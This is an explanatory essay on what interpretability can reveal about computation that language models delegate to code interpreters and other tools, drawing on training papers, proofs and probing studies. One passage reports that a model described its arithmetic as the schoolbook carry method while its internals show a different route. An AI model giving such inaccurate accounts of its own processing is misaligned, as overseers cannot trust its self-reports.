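# What interpretability can say about computation that language models delegate to code interpreters and other tools

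## What happens when a language model hands a computation to a tool?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each run of the network over the text so far, called a forward pass, produces a prediction of the next token. During a forward pass the network computes, layer by layer, a very large set of numbers called activations or hidden states. Interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from these activations and from the network's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

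Many language models can use tools. For example, a model with access to a Python interpreter can write a short program. Separate software then runs the program and adds the output to the text that the model reads. Running the program is delegated computation, meaning that it contributes to the answer but happens outside the network.

In the essay *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that access to a network's internals is a reason for optimism about the risks of advanced AI. They call a neural network a "white box" because its developers can inspect every weight and activation and use an optimisation algorithm to change the weights directly, which nobody can do with the synapses in a human brain. The common objection is that access to these numbers falls well short of understanding them. Delegation raises a separate problem, because even a perfect understanding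 of the network would leave out whatever the interpreter did. The value of white-box access therefore depends on how much of the decisive computation the network does itself. However, a Python program, unlike a list of activations, is text that a programmer can read and run again.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks for the last three digits of 7 to the power 222. The network first processes its context, which is all the text available to it at that moment, here the question and any instructions describing the tools. Every token position has its own activations in every layer, and attention layers carry information from earlier positions to later ones. A researcher with access to the model can record all of this.

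The model then writes the tool call `pow(7, 222, 1000)`, which is Python for raising 7 to the power 222 and keeping the remainder after division by 1000. It generates the call token by token, with a forward pass for each token, so activations exist for the whole call. These activations may carry information about why the model is calling a tool, which numbers belong in the call, and perhaps what the result will be.

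The model then stops generating while the code runs. *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for training models to use a code interpreter, in which software watches for the tag that closes a block of code. When the tag appears, generation pauses and the software sends the code to a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. The model runs no forward passes during this time, so there are no activations to record. The intermediate values are in the interpreter's memory. For example, the usual way to find the last three digits of 7^222 is repeated squaring. The exponent goes through 1, 3, 6, 13, 27, 55, 111 and 222, doubling each time and adding one where necessary. The program keeps only the last three digits at each step, which gives 7, 343, 649, 407, 543, 943, 743 and 49. The interpreter returns 49 and discards the seven earlier values.

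The software now inserts the tool result, the characters "49", into the context between tags that mark it as interpreter output. (If the program had failed, the software in ReTool would have inserted the error message in the same way.) The network processes the added text in further forward passes and writes its answer, which should be 049, so it has to add the leading zero itself.

When the network resumes after the interpreter runs, Feng and colleagues keep the cached numbers that attention uses at later tokens, and compute new ones only for the interpreter's output. This works because, in a model that processes text from left to right, later text does not change the activations at earlier positions. A recording taken at the token "222" in the request therefore cannot contain anything from the interpreter, and the result can influence activations only at its own tokens or later ones.

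Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, write the loop in symbols. With x for the problem, y for reasoning text, c for code, o for output and π_θ for the model with weights θ, the first two turns are:

(y₀, c₀) ∼ π_θ(· | x)

o₀ ∼ CI(c₀)

(y₁, c₁) ∼ π_θ(· | o₀, y₀, c₀, x)

The weights θ appear only in the first and third lines. The interpreter, CI, receives only the code c₀ from the model, so information in the activations that isn't in the code can't affect the delegated computation. The model gets back only the text o₀. This loop can repeat many times. *AgentMath* (2025), another system for mathematics, describes it as "generate-pause-execute-resume" and caps the number of calls per problem.

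Earlier systems did not feed the tool's output back to the model. In *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022), the model wrote a complete program, the interpreter ran it once, and the output served as the answer. A researcher would therefore find activations for writing the program but none for using its result.

The same work shows why developers delegate computation. Gao and colleagues took grade-school word problems and replaced one number in each with a random integer of up to seven digits. Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, solved about 61% of these by writing programs and little more than a fifth by written reasoning. In 16 of 25 cases checked by hand, the written reasoning was nearly the same for the small and the large numbers, which suggests that the model's weakness was arithmetic. Current models are much better at arithmetic than Codex was, but delegating can also save tokens.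 Lin and Xu (2025) point out in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* that a loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens of code, whereas a written account of the same checks grows with every number.

Training can lead a model to delegate more of its computation to tools. As Feng and colleagues trained their model, the share of competition problems for which it wrote code rose to nearly 98%. Its programs became almost five times as long, and its responses shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000. They attribute the initial drop in response length to code replacing calculations that the model had previously written out. These figures come from one training method applied to mathematics, where an interpreter is unusually helpful, so they probably overstate what happens elsewhere.

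### A computation with a shortcut and one without

The calculation above can be done by hand. The fourth power of 7 is 2401, which ends in 401. Multiplying repeatedly by 401 and keeping the last three digits gives 801 for the eighth power, 201 for the twelfth, 601 for the sixteenth and 001 for the twentieth. Multiplying by a number that ends in 001 doesn't change the last three digits, so the last three digits of the powers of 7 repeat every 20 steps. Since 222 is 11 × 20 + 2, the answer is the same as for 7 squared, which is 049.

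A person can do this in a minute, and a model might do something like it internally. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" through an intermediate step for Texas, inside the forward pass. That chain is far simpler than the one for 7 to the power 222, and the finding does not show that any model takes the shortcut. Still, it means that a call to `pow` is weak evidence that the network had no answer of its own, since the network may have computed or recalled one and called the tool anyway.

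The second example is the SHA-256 hash of a random string. SHA-256 is a function that turns any input into 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits, by putting each block of the input through 64 rounds of mixing. No known method gets the output without doing essentially all of that mixing. The string has to be one that nobody has hashed before, because the hash of a common word may well appear in a model's training data, and the model could have memorised it. Guessing is also impractical. Lin and Xu use an idealised hash function in a proof about what tools add to a model, and they put the chance of guessing an output of m bits at 2⁻ᵐ, which is roughly one in 10⁷⁷ for 256 bits.

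So when a model writes a one-line program to hash such a string and then reports the correct digits, they almost certainly came from the program. The source of 049 is uncertain. Most everyday requests, such as sorting a table or fitting a curve, fall between these two cases.

### Kinds of tool

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists Python interpreters, search engines and helper models as tools in current use. Gao and colleagues say that any solver or compiler could replace the interpreter. For interpretability, these tools differ mainly in how much of the delegated work the request spells out.

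- **An interpreter** runs a program that the model wrote, so the request normally lays down the steps. There are exceptions. One line that calls a numerical library can solve a thousand equations in a thousand unknowns, an example that Lin and Xu use, and the line contains nothing about how the library does it.
- **A solver** receives a statement of a problem, such as a set of equations or logical constraints, and looks for a solution by its own procedure. **A proof checker** does a narrower job: it takes a finished proof in a formal language and accepts or rejects it. Somebody else, often the model, had to find the proof.
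- **A search engine** returns documents. Their content does not follow from the request at all, and the same query may bring back different pages next week.
- **A called model** is a second neural network that the first one uses as a tool. It has activations of its own, which a recording of the first model does not include.

### Methods that read activations and methods that change them

Some interpretability methods read a model's activations without changing the forward pass. The simplest is the probe, a small classifier that learns to detect one property from activations. A researcher could record activations just before a model either calls a tool or answers directly, label each recording with what the model did, train a probe on these examples, and test it on new cases. The usual score is AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one;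 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A high score shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it.

A probe only finds what the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels. It learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of components, using only a few at a time. Each component, or feature, is a direction in activation space and often corresponds to a recognisable concept. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that the dictionaries have unpredictable gaps and that someone still has to work out what each feature means.

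An attribution graph is an estimated map, for one prompt, of which features influenced which others and the output. Lindsey and colleagues used such graphs to find the step from Dallas to Texas to Austin. They build the graphs on a "replacement model", an approximate copy of the network with more interpretable parts, so a graph is a hypothesis about the original network. By their own estimate, the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which lends some support to the objection that access is not understanding. A graph for the answer 049 above could lead back to the "49" in the tool result but no further, because the path before that point ran through the interpreter.

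In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own method, the natural language autoencoder, one model turns an activation into a text description, a second rebuilds the activation from the description alone, and training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. The versions they evaluated recovered 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. The descriptions are easy to read but sometimes wrong. For example, given a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. The general theme tends to be right even when the specifics are not. This is a weakness for studying delegated computation, where researchers often want the specifics. If a description mentioned 49 before the tool had run, a researcher would need to check it by some other method.

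Researchers can also intervene on activations to test whether something in them has an effect. In steering, they add a vector to the activations during a forward pass and check whether the model's behaviour changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made such a vector by editing a description. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme on "rabbit", they changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt both versions as activations, and added the difference between them at the end of the first line. The rhyme changed about half the time.

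Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. For example, the model might be asked for 7 to the power 222 in one run and 7 to the power 223 in another. If copying the activations at some position from the second run into the first makes the model write 223 in its request to the tool, those activations carried the exponent. In a closely related experiment, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for Texas with those for California, and the model answered Sacramento.

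All of these interventions act on the network, so they can change which program the model writes or how it interprets the output, but they can't change the squaring, which the tool does.

### What training shapes

A training transcript for a tool-using model mixes text that the model wrote with text that came from tools, and the usual recipes treat the two differently. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example transcripts, the loss measures how improbable the model found each target token. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues give it as

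L = −(1 / Σ δⱼ) Σ δⱼ log P(Xⱼ | X₍<ⱼ₎)

where Xⱼ is the token at position j and δⱼ is a switch: 1 for reasoning and code, 0 for execution output. Tokens with δⱼ = 0 stay in the context, but the model gets no credit or blame for predicting them.

Reinforcement learning usually follows the same convention. The model attempts a problem and receives a reward, and an update makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable. Ye and colleagues leave tool results out of the loss because the model did not produce them, so they do not reflect its decisions. Feng and colleagues leave them out to keep training stable. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that work in a computer terminal, notes that under this convention all of the terminal's output enters the forward computation but is left out of the loss.

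A gradient measures how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each weight, and computing it requires an unbroken chain of differentiable steps. The interpreter breaks this chain because it takes in and returns characters. Reinforcement learning can work without gradients through the interpreter. It takes the interpreter's result as given and adjusts the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, in proportion to how well the attempt turned out. If the model correctly answers 049, `pow(7, 222, 1000)` becomes more probable in similar contexts. Training also changes how the network processes the "49" that the interpreter returned, because the tokens of the final answer depended, through attention, on activations at that position. Training therefore affects how the model writes the request and uses the result, but not how the interpreter computes it.

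Training also doesn't necessarily test whether the computation was useful. The reward in ReTool is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else, so a model that had found the answer internally and wrote `print(49)` would get the same reward as one that wrote out the power.

Recent work has begun to question the exclusion of tool results from the training loss. When *Tool-Star* (2025) included them while training a small model with several tools, the reward quickly collapsed to −1, although earlier experiments with a single tool had not shown this problem. Shrivastava and colleagues instead kept the reinforcement-learning loss on the model's own tokens and added a separate loss, with a weight of 0.05, for predicting what the terminal would print. On TerminalBench-2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks, this raised the single-attempt success rate of Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba,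 from 5.17% with ordinary training to 10.79%. With a weight of 0.2, runs could degenerate into commands whose output was easy to predict and no longer useful.

In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) made a similar change during supervised fine-tuning, with more mixed results. After further training with reinforcement learning, their smaller model did better at every number of attempts, while the larger one did slightly worse with one attempt and better with sixteen. *Model What Matters* (2026) trains only on selected parts of the output, which it chooses using the model's later responses.

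For interpretability, the side measurements in these studies matter more than the success rates. Shrivastava and colleagues tested how well their models predicted terminal output in transcripts that a different model had produced. Ordinary reinforcement learning barely changed this ability. With the added loss, the prediction error of Qwen3-14B fell from 0.24 to 0.07 on tasks like those in training, but only from 0.39 to 0.31 on less familiar ones. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model only on its own tokens made it worse at predicting terminal output. How much of a result a network anticipates seems to depend partly on a choice made in training. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the probabilities the models gave to the output, not their activations. Anticipation can also only help when the output is partly predictable, as a file listing or a failed test often is,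 unlike the hash of a fresh random string.

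## Can the answer be in the activations before the tool has run?

For one idealised kind of tool, the answer cannot be in the activations before the tool has run. The short proof comes from Lin and Xu, who wanted to explain why tools make language models more capable. The same reasoning implies a limit on what interpretability can find before a tool returns its result.

They describe a model by the trajectories it can produce, where a trajectory y is everything that follows the problem x in the context, including tool calls and results. The support of a model p is the set of trajectories with a probability above zero:

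supp(p) = { y : p(y | x) > 0 }

A language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some tiny probability, so this set is too large to be informative. The empirical support keeps only the trajectories whose probability reaches a threshold ε:

supp_ε(p) = { y : p(y | x) ≥ ε }

Both definitions come from earlier work on reinforcement learning, which argued that training on text alone only reweights trajectories a model could already produce. Lin and Xu claim that a tool adds new trajectories.

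### An output that no model can predict

Their proof uses a random oracle, the idealised hash function mentioned earlier. It answers each new input with m bits chosen uniformly at random. If the same input comes again, it repeats its earlier answer. Let H(x) be the output for an input that nobody has tried before, and let G be the m-bit string that a model writes without calling the oracle. The oracle's choice is independent of the model's weights and of its context, so it is independent of G. The chance of a match is a sum over all possible strings g:

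P(G = H(x)) = Σ P(G = g) · P(H(x) = g) = 2⁻ᵐ · Σ P(G = g) = 2⁻ᵐ

The probabilities of the guesses add up to 1 however the model distributes them, so a cleverer way of guessing makes no difference.

A model that can call the oracle simply receives H(x). Suppose a tool-using model p_TIR (the letters stand for tool-integrated reasoning) and a text-only model q_text are otherwise identical, and y* is a trajectory that contains the correct output. Then

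q_text(y* | x) = p_TIR(y* | x) · 2⁻ᵐ

If the tool-using model produces y* half the time and m is 20, the text-only model produces it about once in two million attempts. With a threshold of ε = 0.01, y* is in the empirical support of the tool-using model but not in that of the text-only model.

Lin and Xu do not discuss probes, but the derivation also applies when G is the output of any function of the activations recorded before the oracle returns. Those activations depend on the weights and the context, and the oracle's choice depends on neither. Over many fresh inputs, a probe for the whole output will therefore be right at a rate of 2⁻ᵐ, and a probe for a single bit will have an AUROC of 0.5. Neither a larger probe nor more training on other inputs and outputs would help, because the oracle chooses each output separately. If a probe did do better in such an experiment, the likely explanation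 would be a leak, such as an input that was not really new.

Some real tools come close to this, such as a hardware random number generator and, partly, a search engine. Lin and Xu treat a search result as a function of the query and the state of the index at that moment, which the model doesn't know. The model is less likely to reproduce a result that is harder to predict from the query. It may well anticipate the general content of a page, but its activations cannot contain a share price that changed this morning.

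### Gaps in the proof

The full theorem is that, for some threshold and some family of problems, the empirical support of the text-only model is a strict subset of the tool-using model's. Lin and Xu use the random oracle to show that there is a trajectory only the tool-using model has. They also have to show that the tool-using model keeps every trajectory the text-only model has, and they argue that it does because it can always choose not to call the tool.

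This establishes the inclusion for plain support, where any probability above zero is enough, but not for the thresholded version in the theorem. For example, a text-only model might write a solution with probability 0.6. A tool-using model that calls its tool on nine attempts out of ten can write that solution with probability at most 0.1. With ε = 0.5, the solution is in the text-only model's empirical support but not in the tool-using model's. In effect, one half of the proof uses a model that never calls the tool, and the other half uses a model that does.

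The gap is easy to repair, because the theorem only has to hold for some family of problems. On oracle problems where the text-only model spreads its guesses evenly over all 2ᵐ outputs, none of its trajectories reaches ε for large m, so its empirical support is empty and the inclusion is trivial. It doesn't follow that, in general, access to a tool can only add to what a model does. Lin and Xu's NeurIPS abstract still describes the work as "the first formal proof" that tools expand a model's capabilities.

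There is also evidence that, in practice, a model that ignores its tool is not equivalent to a model without one. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave open Qwen3 models access to Python on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems. The two models trained for long written reasoning almost never used it, with 0.07 calls per attempt for the smaller model and none for the larger. Their accuracy still fell, from 54.3% to 50.3% for the smaller model and from 66.0% to 58.0% for the larger.

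The rate of 2⁻ᵐ is a proven limit for the random oracle, but only a reasonable expectation for real hash functions. In a plain-language summary, Lin and Xu (2025) write that a text-only model's "only strategy is to guess" the output of a cryptographic hash function. That is true of the oracle, but a model that knows how SHA-256 works could in principle write out every round of mixing, although the result would be very long and a single mistake would make the answer wrong.

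### Determined by the request, but hard to extract

Most programs that models write are deterministic, so they print the same output given the same code and starting state. Some interpreters, including the one used by Cheng and colleagues, keep variables between calls, so the output of `print(total)` depends on earlier code. That code is usually in the transcript too. The text before the call therefore determines the result, unless the program reads a clock, a changing file or a source of random numbers.

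In classical information theory, this means that the answer is already there. Claude Shannon's measure of the information that X carries about Y is

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y and H(Y | X) is what remains once X is known. If the request X fixes the output Y, nothing remains, and X carries all the information about Y. The same holds for the activations, since those in the lowest layer identify every token of the request. But it often holds for the user's question too, before the model has done any work, so this cannot be what researchers mean when they ask whether a network has the answer.

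Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that fits the question better. They start by fixing a set V of predictors that an observer is able to use, for example all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is the smallest average error that any predictor in V achieves:

H_V(Y | X) = inf E[ −log f[x](y) ], taken over all f in V

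Here f[x](y) is the probability that the predictor f gives to the outcome y after seeing x. The V-information is the improvement over predicting without seeing x, written ∅:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

V-information equals Shannon information if V contains every possible predictor, but it can be much smaller if V is restricted. For example, an encrypted message and its decrypted version carry the same Shannon information about the message's subject, because unlimited computation could turn each into the other. But if V is a set of ordinary text classifiers, the encrypted version has close to zero V-information about the subject.

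A small example shows how a network can change this quantity. Suppose a request asks for the exclusive-or of two random bits, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The request determines the answer, so it carries one bit of Shannon information about it. Let V be the set of logistic probes, which take a weighted sum of their inputs and turn it into a probability. Given the two raw bits, the best probe always gives a probability of one half, so the V-information is 0. Suppose a layer of the network then multiplies the bits and stores the product as an activation. The probe can now compute x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which equals the exclusive-or, and the V-information rises to a full bit even though the multiplication added no information from outside the request.

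*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* points out that activations may encode something in a highly nonlinear form, with high total information but low usable information. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks an answer.

Xu and colleagues discuss one-way functions, which are easy to compute forwards and hard to invert. A request to hash a string contains the input, so it only requires the easy direction. If V includes every efficient program, the request carries all 256 bits of usable information about the SHA-256 output, because one of those programs is SHA-256. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar situation for pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short seed into a long sequence. An observer without the seed cannot tell the sequence from true randomness in any reasonable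 amount of time. A probe on the request has the equivalent of the seed, because the input is in the text. It still can't predict the hash, because a small probe can't compute SHA-256 and the network has almost certainly not computed it either.

This creates a problem for larger probes, because a probe powerful enough to compute the answer from the request will succeed whether or not the network has computed anything. Researchers met a similar problem when they probed language models for grammar. A theorem called the data processing inequality implies that activations cannot carry more Shannon information about a property than the text they were computed from. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) considers the reply that a network makes information easier to extract, but warns that ease of extraction is hard to define. Even a probe with one hidden layer can represent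 any function if the layer is large enough. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) notes that the activations of BERT, an early language model, provably contain the same information as the original sentence but are far more useful in practice.

*Conditional probing* (2021) offers a practical way to measure what a given type of probe can extract from activations beyond what it can extract from a baseline. For a tool call, a researcher could train one small probe on the raw tokens of the request and an identical one on activations from a late layer. If only the second probe predicts the results of new requests, the network has done some of the computation. If both succeed, the task was easy enough for the probe to do from the tokens alone.

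### What a loop costs in tokens

Lin and Xu's other theoretical argument builds on the point that a loop stays short as code but gets long when written out as reasoning. It applies to ordinary deterministic programs, so it covers much more of what models delegate.

One of their examples is a competition problem about polygons inscribed in a circle of radius a + b, with m sides of length a and n sides of length b. The question is how many pairs (m, n), with both numbers between 1 and 100, allow such a polygon for some a and b that differ. The model first reasons in text. With x as the ratio of a to a + b, it reduces the problem to whether

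m · arcsin(x/2) + n · arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π

has a solution between 0 and 1 other than x = ½. It then writes a program of under thirty lines that loops over all 10,000 pairs. For each pair, the program checks on both sides of ½ whether the left-hand side minus π changes sign. The interpreter returns 940.

If each pair took 50 tokens, writing out the same search would take 500,000 tokens, about thirty times the 16,384 that Lin and Xu allowed per response.

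They turn this into a theorem by grouping trajectories into strategies. Two trajectories belong to the same strategy if they solve the problem with the same core algorithm, and a strategy is feasible under a budget of B tokens if the model can produce a trajectory that follows it within that budget. The theorem says that there is a problem size n_B such that, for any budget B, the text-only model has strictly fewer feasible strategies. The proof chooses the size after the budget, so it supports a weaker claim, that for every budget some problem size is too large. Read literally, the theorem says that a single problem size is too large for every budget, which is false because a written calculation of fixed size has a finite length and fits in a large enough budget. The subscript in n_B suggests that they meant the weaker claim.

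The program's constant token count also depends on the program generating its data or loading it from somewhere else, because Lin and Xu count the prompt and the tool's input towards the budget. Their system of a thousand equations in a thousand unknowns has a million coefficients. If the model has to read or write them, the tool-using version is enormous as well, and there is no real saving.

The theorem compares strategies rather than answers, which is its main limitation for interpretability. The polygon problem has a much shorter solution than the loop. The sign changes depend only on the values at x = 0, ½ and 1. The difference is positive at 0 when n is greater than 6, at 1 when m is greater than 6, and at ½ when m + n is at least 13. To the left of ½, the sign changes when n is below 6 and m + n is at least 13, which gives 89 + 90 + 91 + 92 + 93 = 455 pairs. It also changes there when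 n is above 6 and m + n is at most 12, which adds 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15. By symmetry, another 470 pairs have a sign change to the right of ½. No pair is in both groups, so the total is 940.

A model could write this in a few hundred tokens and know the answer before it ran any code. Its activations would then contain the result but not the 10,000 separate checks. A loop in the request is therefore good evidence that the loop ran outside the network, but much weaker evidence that the network had no other way to get the number.

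### How much the tool adds in practice

Lin and Xu tested their claims on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it by reinforcement learning to use Python on 10,000 mathematics problems, then compared it with a text-only model on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on 512 of the hardest problems from the Omni-MATH collection. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

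| Benchmark | With Python, k = 1 | Text only, k = 1 | With Python, k = 256 | Text only, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.3% | 63.3% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 68.4% | 51.8% | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 51.3% | 35.9% | 82.0% | 68.4% |

The tool-using model is ahead at every k. The AIME gaps at 256 attempts are small, at two problems out of 30 in one year and three out of 30 in the other. The Omni-MATH result is more solid. Within 256 attempts, 15.4% of the problems were solvable only with Python, and 1.8% only without it. The 1.8% is another sign that a model with a tool can't solve everything it could solve without one, although chance could explain some of it.

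These results don't isolate the effect of the tool. Lin and Xu also trained a text-only model by reinforcement learning, but they label the text-only model in this comparison only as Qwen3-8B, while they mark the tool-using model as trained. If the label means the original model, the gap includes the effect of the training. Short answers also make the measure harder to interpret. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, or about ten bits. Somebody guessing at random would hit it at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time, but would have almost no chance of hitting a 256-bit hash.

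The tool-using model's advantage extends beyond problems that amount to running a known algorithm. Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, rate each Omni-MATH problem on how far computation alone would solve it. The gap was widest for the most algorithmic problems, but the tool-using model was still about 9 percentage points ahead on the most abstract ones at 256 attempts. They attribute this lead to models using code to explore, for instance by trying small cases to find a pattern. The difference in training might account for part of this lead.

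Cheng and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because they tested the same trained models with and without Python. On AIME 2025, their 30-billion-parameter model scored 99.2% with Python and 89.2% without it, while their 4-billion-parameter model scored 96.7% and 79.2%. So both models could usually solve the AIME problems without the tool. On APEX 2025, a much harder set of olympiad problems, the larger model scored 16.7% with Python and zero without it. However, these scores are for complete responses of up to 80,000 tokens, so they don't imply that the answer was available in a single forward pass when the model called the tool.

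A model can also settle on an answer before calling the tool. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, a Qwen3 model works through a counting problem in text and arrives at 2420/32, or 75.625, which is impossible for a count. It then makes a single tool call, with the same mistaken assumptions written into the code. The program contributes only the rounding, which hides the mistake. It prints 75, and the model gives that as its answer. The correct answer is 88.

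### Tools for models with a fixed memory

*When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general theory of which tools make a model more powerful, but for a different kind of network. Recurrent models read a text one token at a time and summarise everything so far in a state of fixed size. A state of B bits can take at most 2ᴮ different values.

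A tool with a finite memory and a fixed list of commands and replies provably adds almost nothing to what a model can compute. For example, a tool might remember only whether the input contained an odd number of 1s. A model could keep that bit in its own state and never need to call the tool. In general, a model can replace a tool with |M| possible memory states by storing about log₂|M| extra bits. For any tool of this type, there is therefore a somewhat larger model that holds the result internally before any call.

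Python doesn't fit this description, because it accepts whole programs instead of a fixed list of commands. Zubić and colleagues warn that a tool with one bit of memory could perform unlimited computation if its reply can be any function of the whole command. "Almost nothing" is also relative to the size of the tool. A computer with one gigabyte of memory has a finite number of states, but absorbing it would take eight billion bits.

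An unlimited tape, by contrast, lets a model of fixed size imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The model only needs commands to read the current cell, write to it, and move one cell left or right. At each step, it reads a symbol, looks up the machine's rule for that symbol, writes the new symbol and moves.

Zubić and colleagues show the difference with a task in which the model reads two strings of n bits and must decide whether they are equal. Without a tool, the model needs at least 2ⁿ states. Suppose two different strings u and u′ left it in the same state after the first half of the input. If u came next, the model would give the same answer in both cases, and one of those answers would be wrong. Each possible first string therefore needs its own state, so the model has to store all n bits. With a tape as its tool, a single model can handle every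 n by crossing off matching bits one pair at a time.

Unlike an interpreter, the tape stores data without processing it. Every comparison still happens in the model, so a complete recording of the model's states would include each step, even though no single state contained the strings. An interpreter moves the steps outside the model too, so the recording would not include them.

None of this applies directly to the transformers behind most current language models. Attention can access every earlier token, so a transformer's working memory grows with the text. In the equality task, the first string remains available while the model processes the second, so the argument about 2ⁿ states no longer applies. Transformers are limited instead by their fixed number of layers, which restricts how many sequential steps they can perform before producing the next token. Written reasoning gets around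 this by adding more forward passes. Zubić and colleagues leave transformers to future work. Their theorems also concern what a network of a given size could do with ideal weights, not what training produces.

### When the network can do the sum itself

For easy problems, researchers have watched a network compute an answer that people would normally leave to a calculator. In the best-known case, from March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an October 2024 model that is now several generations old, completed "calc: 36+59=". The attribution graph had two main paths, which together produced 95. One estimated the size of the sum, with a feature for results near 92. The other used features that act like entries in a memorised addition table to work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

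When asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the graph shows a different one. So a model's description of its own arithmetic, including a remark that it needs a calculator, is poor evidence of what its network has computed.

The same table entry, a feature for 6 plus 9, was also active in contexts with no explicit sum, such as when the model predicted the year in a citation from the journal's volume number and founding year. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, so the model was using the feature. In another prompt, a line of Python beginning `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==`, the graph showed the model computing 9 as a step toward 27 without writing the 9 down.

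In all of these prompts, the model had to supply the number itself. The results show that a network from 2024 could have had 95 in its activations before a calculator returned it, but not that the same features become active while a model writes `36+59` into a tool call, when it doesn't have to output the sum next. The same circuit would not be enough to add two nine-digit numbers.

The boundary depends on the model as well as the task. Cheng and colleagues' larger model needed Python less often on AIME than their smaller one did, and both had tens of thousands of tokens to work with before answering. A proof can rule out the answer being in the activations only when the weights and context do not determine it at all. In other cases, one model can need to run a line of code that another could do without, and nobody can tell from the code alone whether a given model needs it.

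## What do the activations reveal about the request?

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether four small open models needed a tool by taking it away, then searched the models' activations for signs of the need and of the decision to call. A model also has to decide which tool to call and what to put in the call. For a code interpreter, the call contains the program itself, which researchers have had less success in reading or changing than the decisions about whether to call a tool and which one to call.

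Most of the evidence comes from open models because anyone can record and edit their activations. The largest has 70 billion parameters, and all are far smaller than frontier systems. Several experiments also gave the models no chance to reason in writing before they acted, though current systems usually do so.

### Whether to call a tool

Cheng, Fan and colleagues gave each model every question ten times without tools. They counted a tool as unnecessary for that model on that question if all ten answers were right, and necessary otherwise. The questions were 4,000 arithmetic problems, from "21 + 59" to chains of up to 39 numbers, and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability. They then repeated the questions with a calculator or a search tool available and recorded whether the model called it.

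Depending on the model, 26.5 to 54.0% of decisions on arithmetic and 30.8 to 41.8% on TruthfulQA did not match the need. The call rates in this table are for arithmetic and were calculated from the counts in the study.

| Model | Calls when the tool is necessary | Calls when it is unnecessary | Mismatch, arithmetic | Mismatch, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 41.7% | 31.1% |
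| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 26.5% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% | 38.5% | 30.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% | 54.0% | 32.8% |

Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator more often for problems it could solve reliably than for problems it couldn't. The mismatch rate counts unnecessary calls and missed calls equally, although their consequences differ. Most of Qwen3-8B's arithmetic mismatches were calculator calls for sums it could do anyway, which only waste time. In most of the Llama models' mismatches, they skipped the calculator on problems they sometimes got wrong. "Necessary" means only that the model is unreliable on its own, so a "necessary" search might not help with a question that many web pages answer wrongly.

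Cheng, Fan and colleagues trained two linear probes at every layer and at each of the last 20 tokens of the question, one to predict whether the model needed the tool and one to predict whether it would call it. They scored the probes with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance. On arithmetic, the need probe scored above 0.4 across much of the middle and late layers of most models. The models' actual calls scored only 0.22 for Qwen3-8B and 0.15 for Llama-3.1-8B as predictions of need, so the activations were a better guide to need than the models' behaviour. On TruthfulQA, the need probe reached 0.4 at far fewer positions, perhaps because the wording of a factual question gives little sign of how hard it is. The call probe did well almost everywhere.

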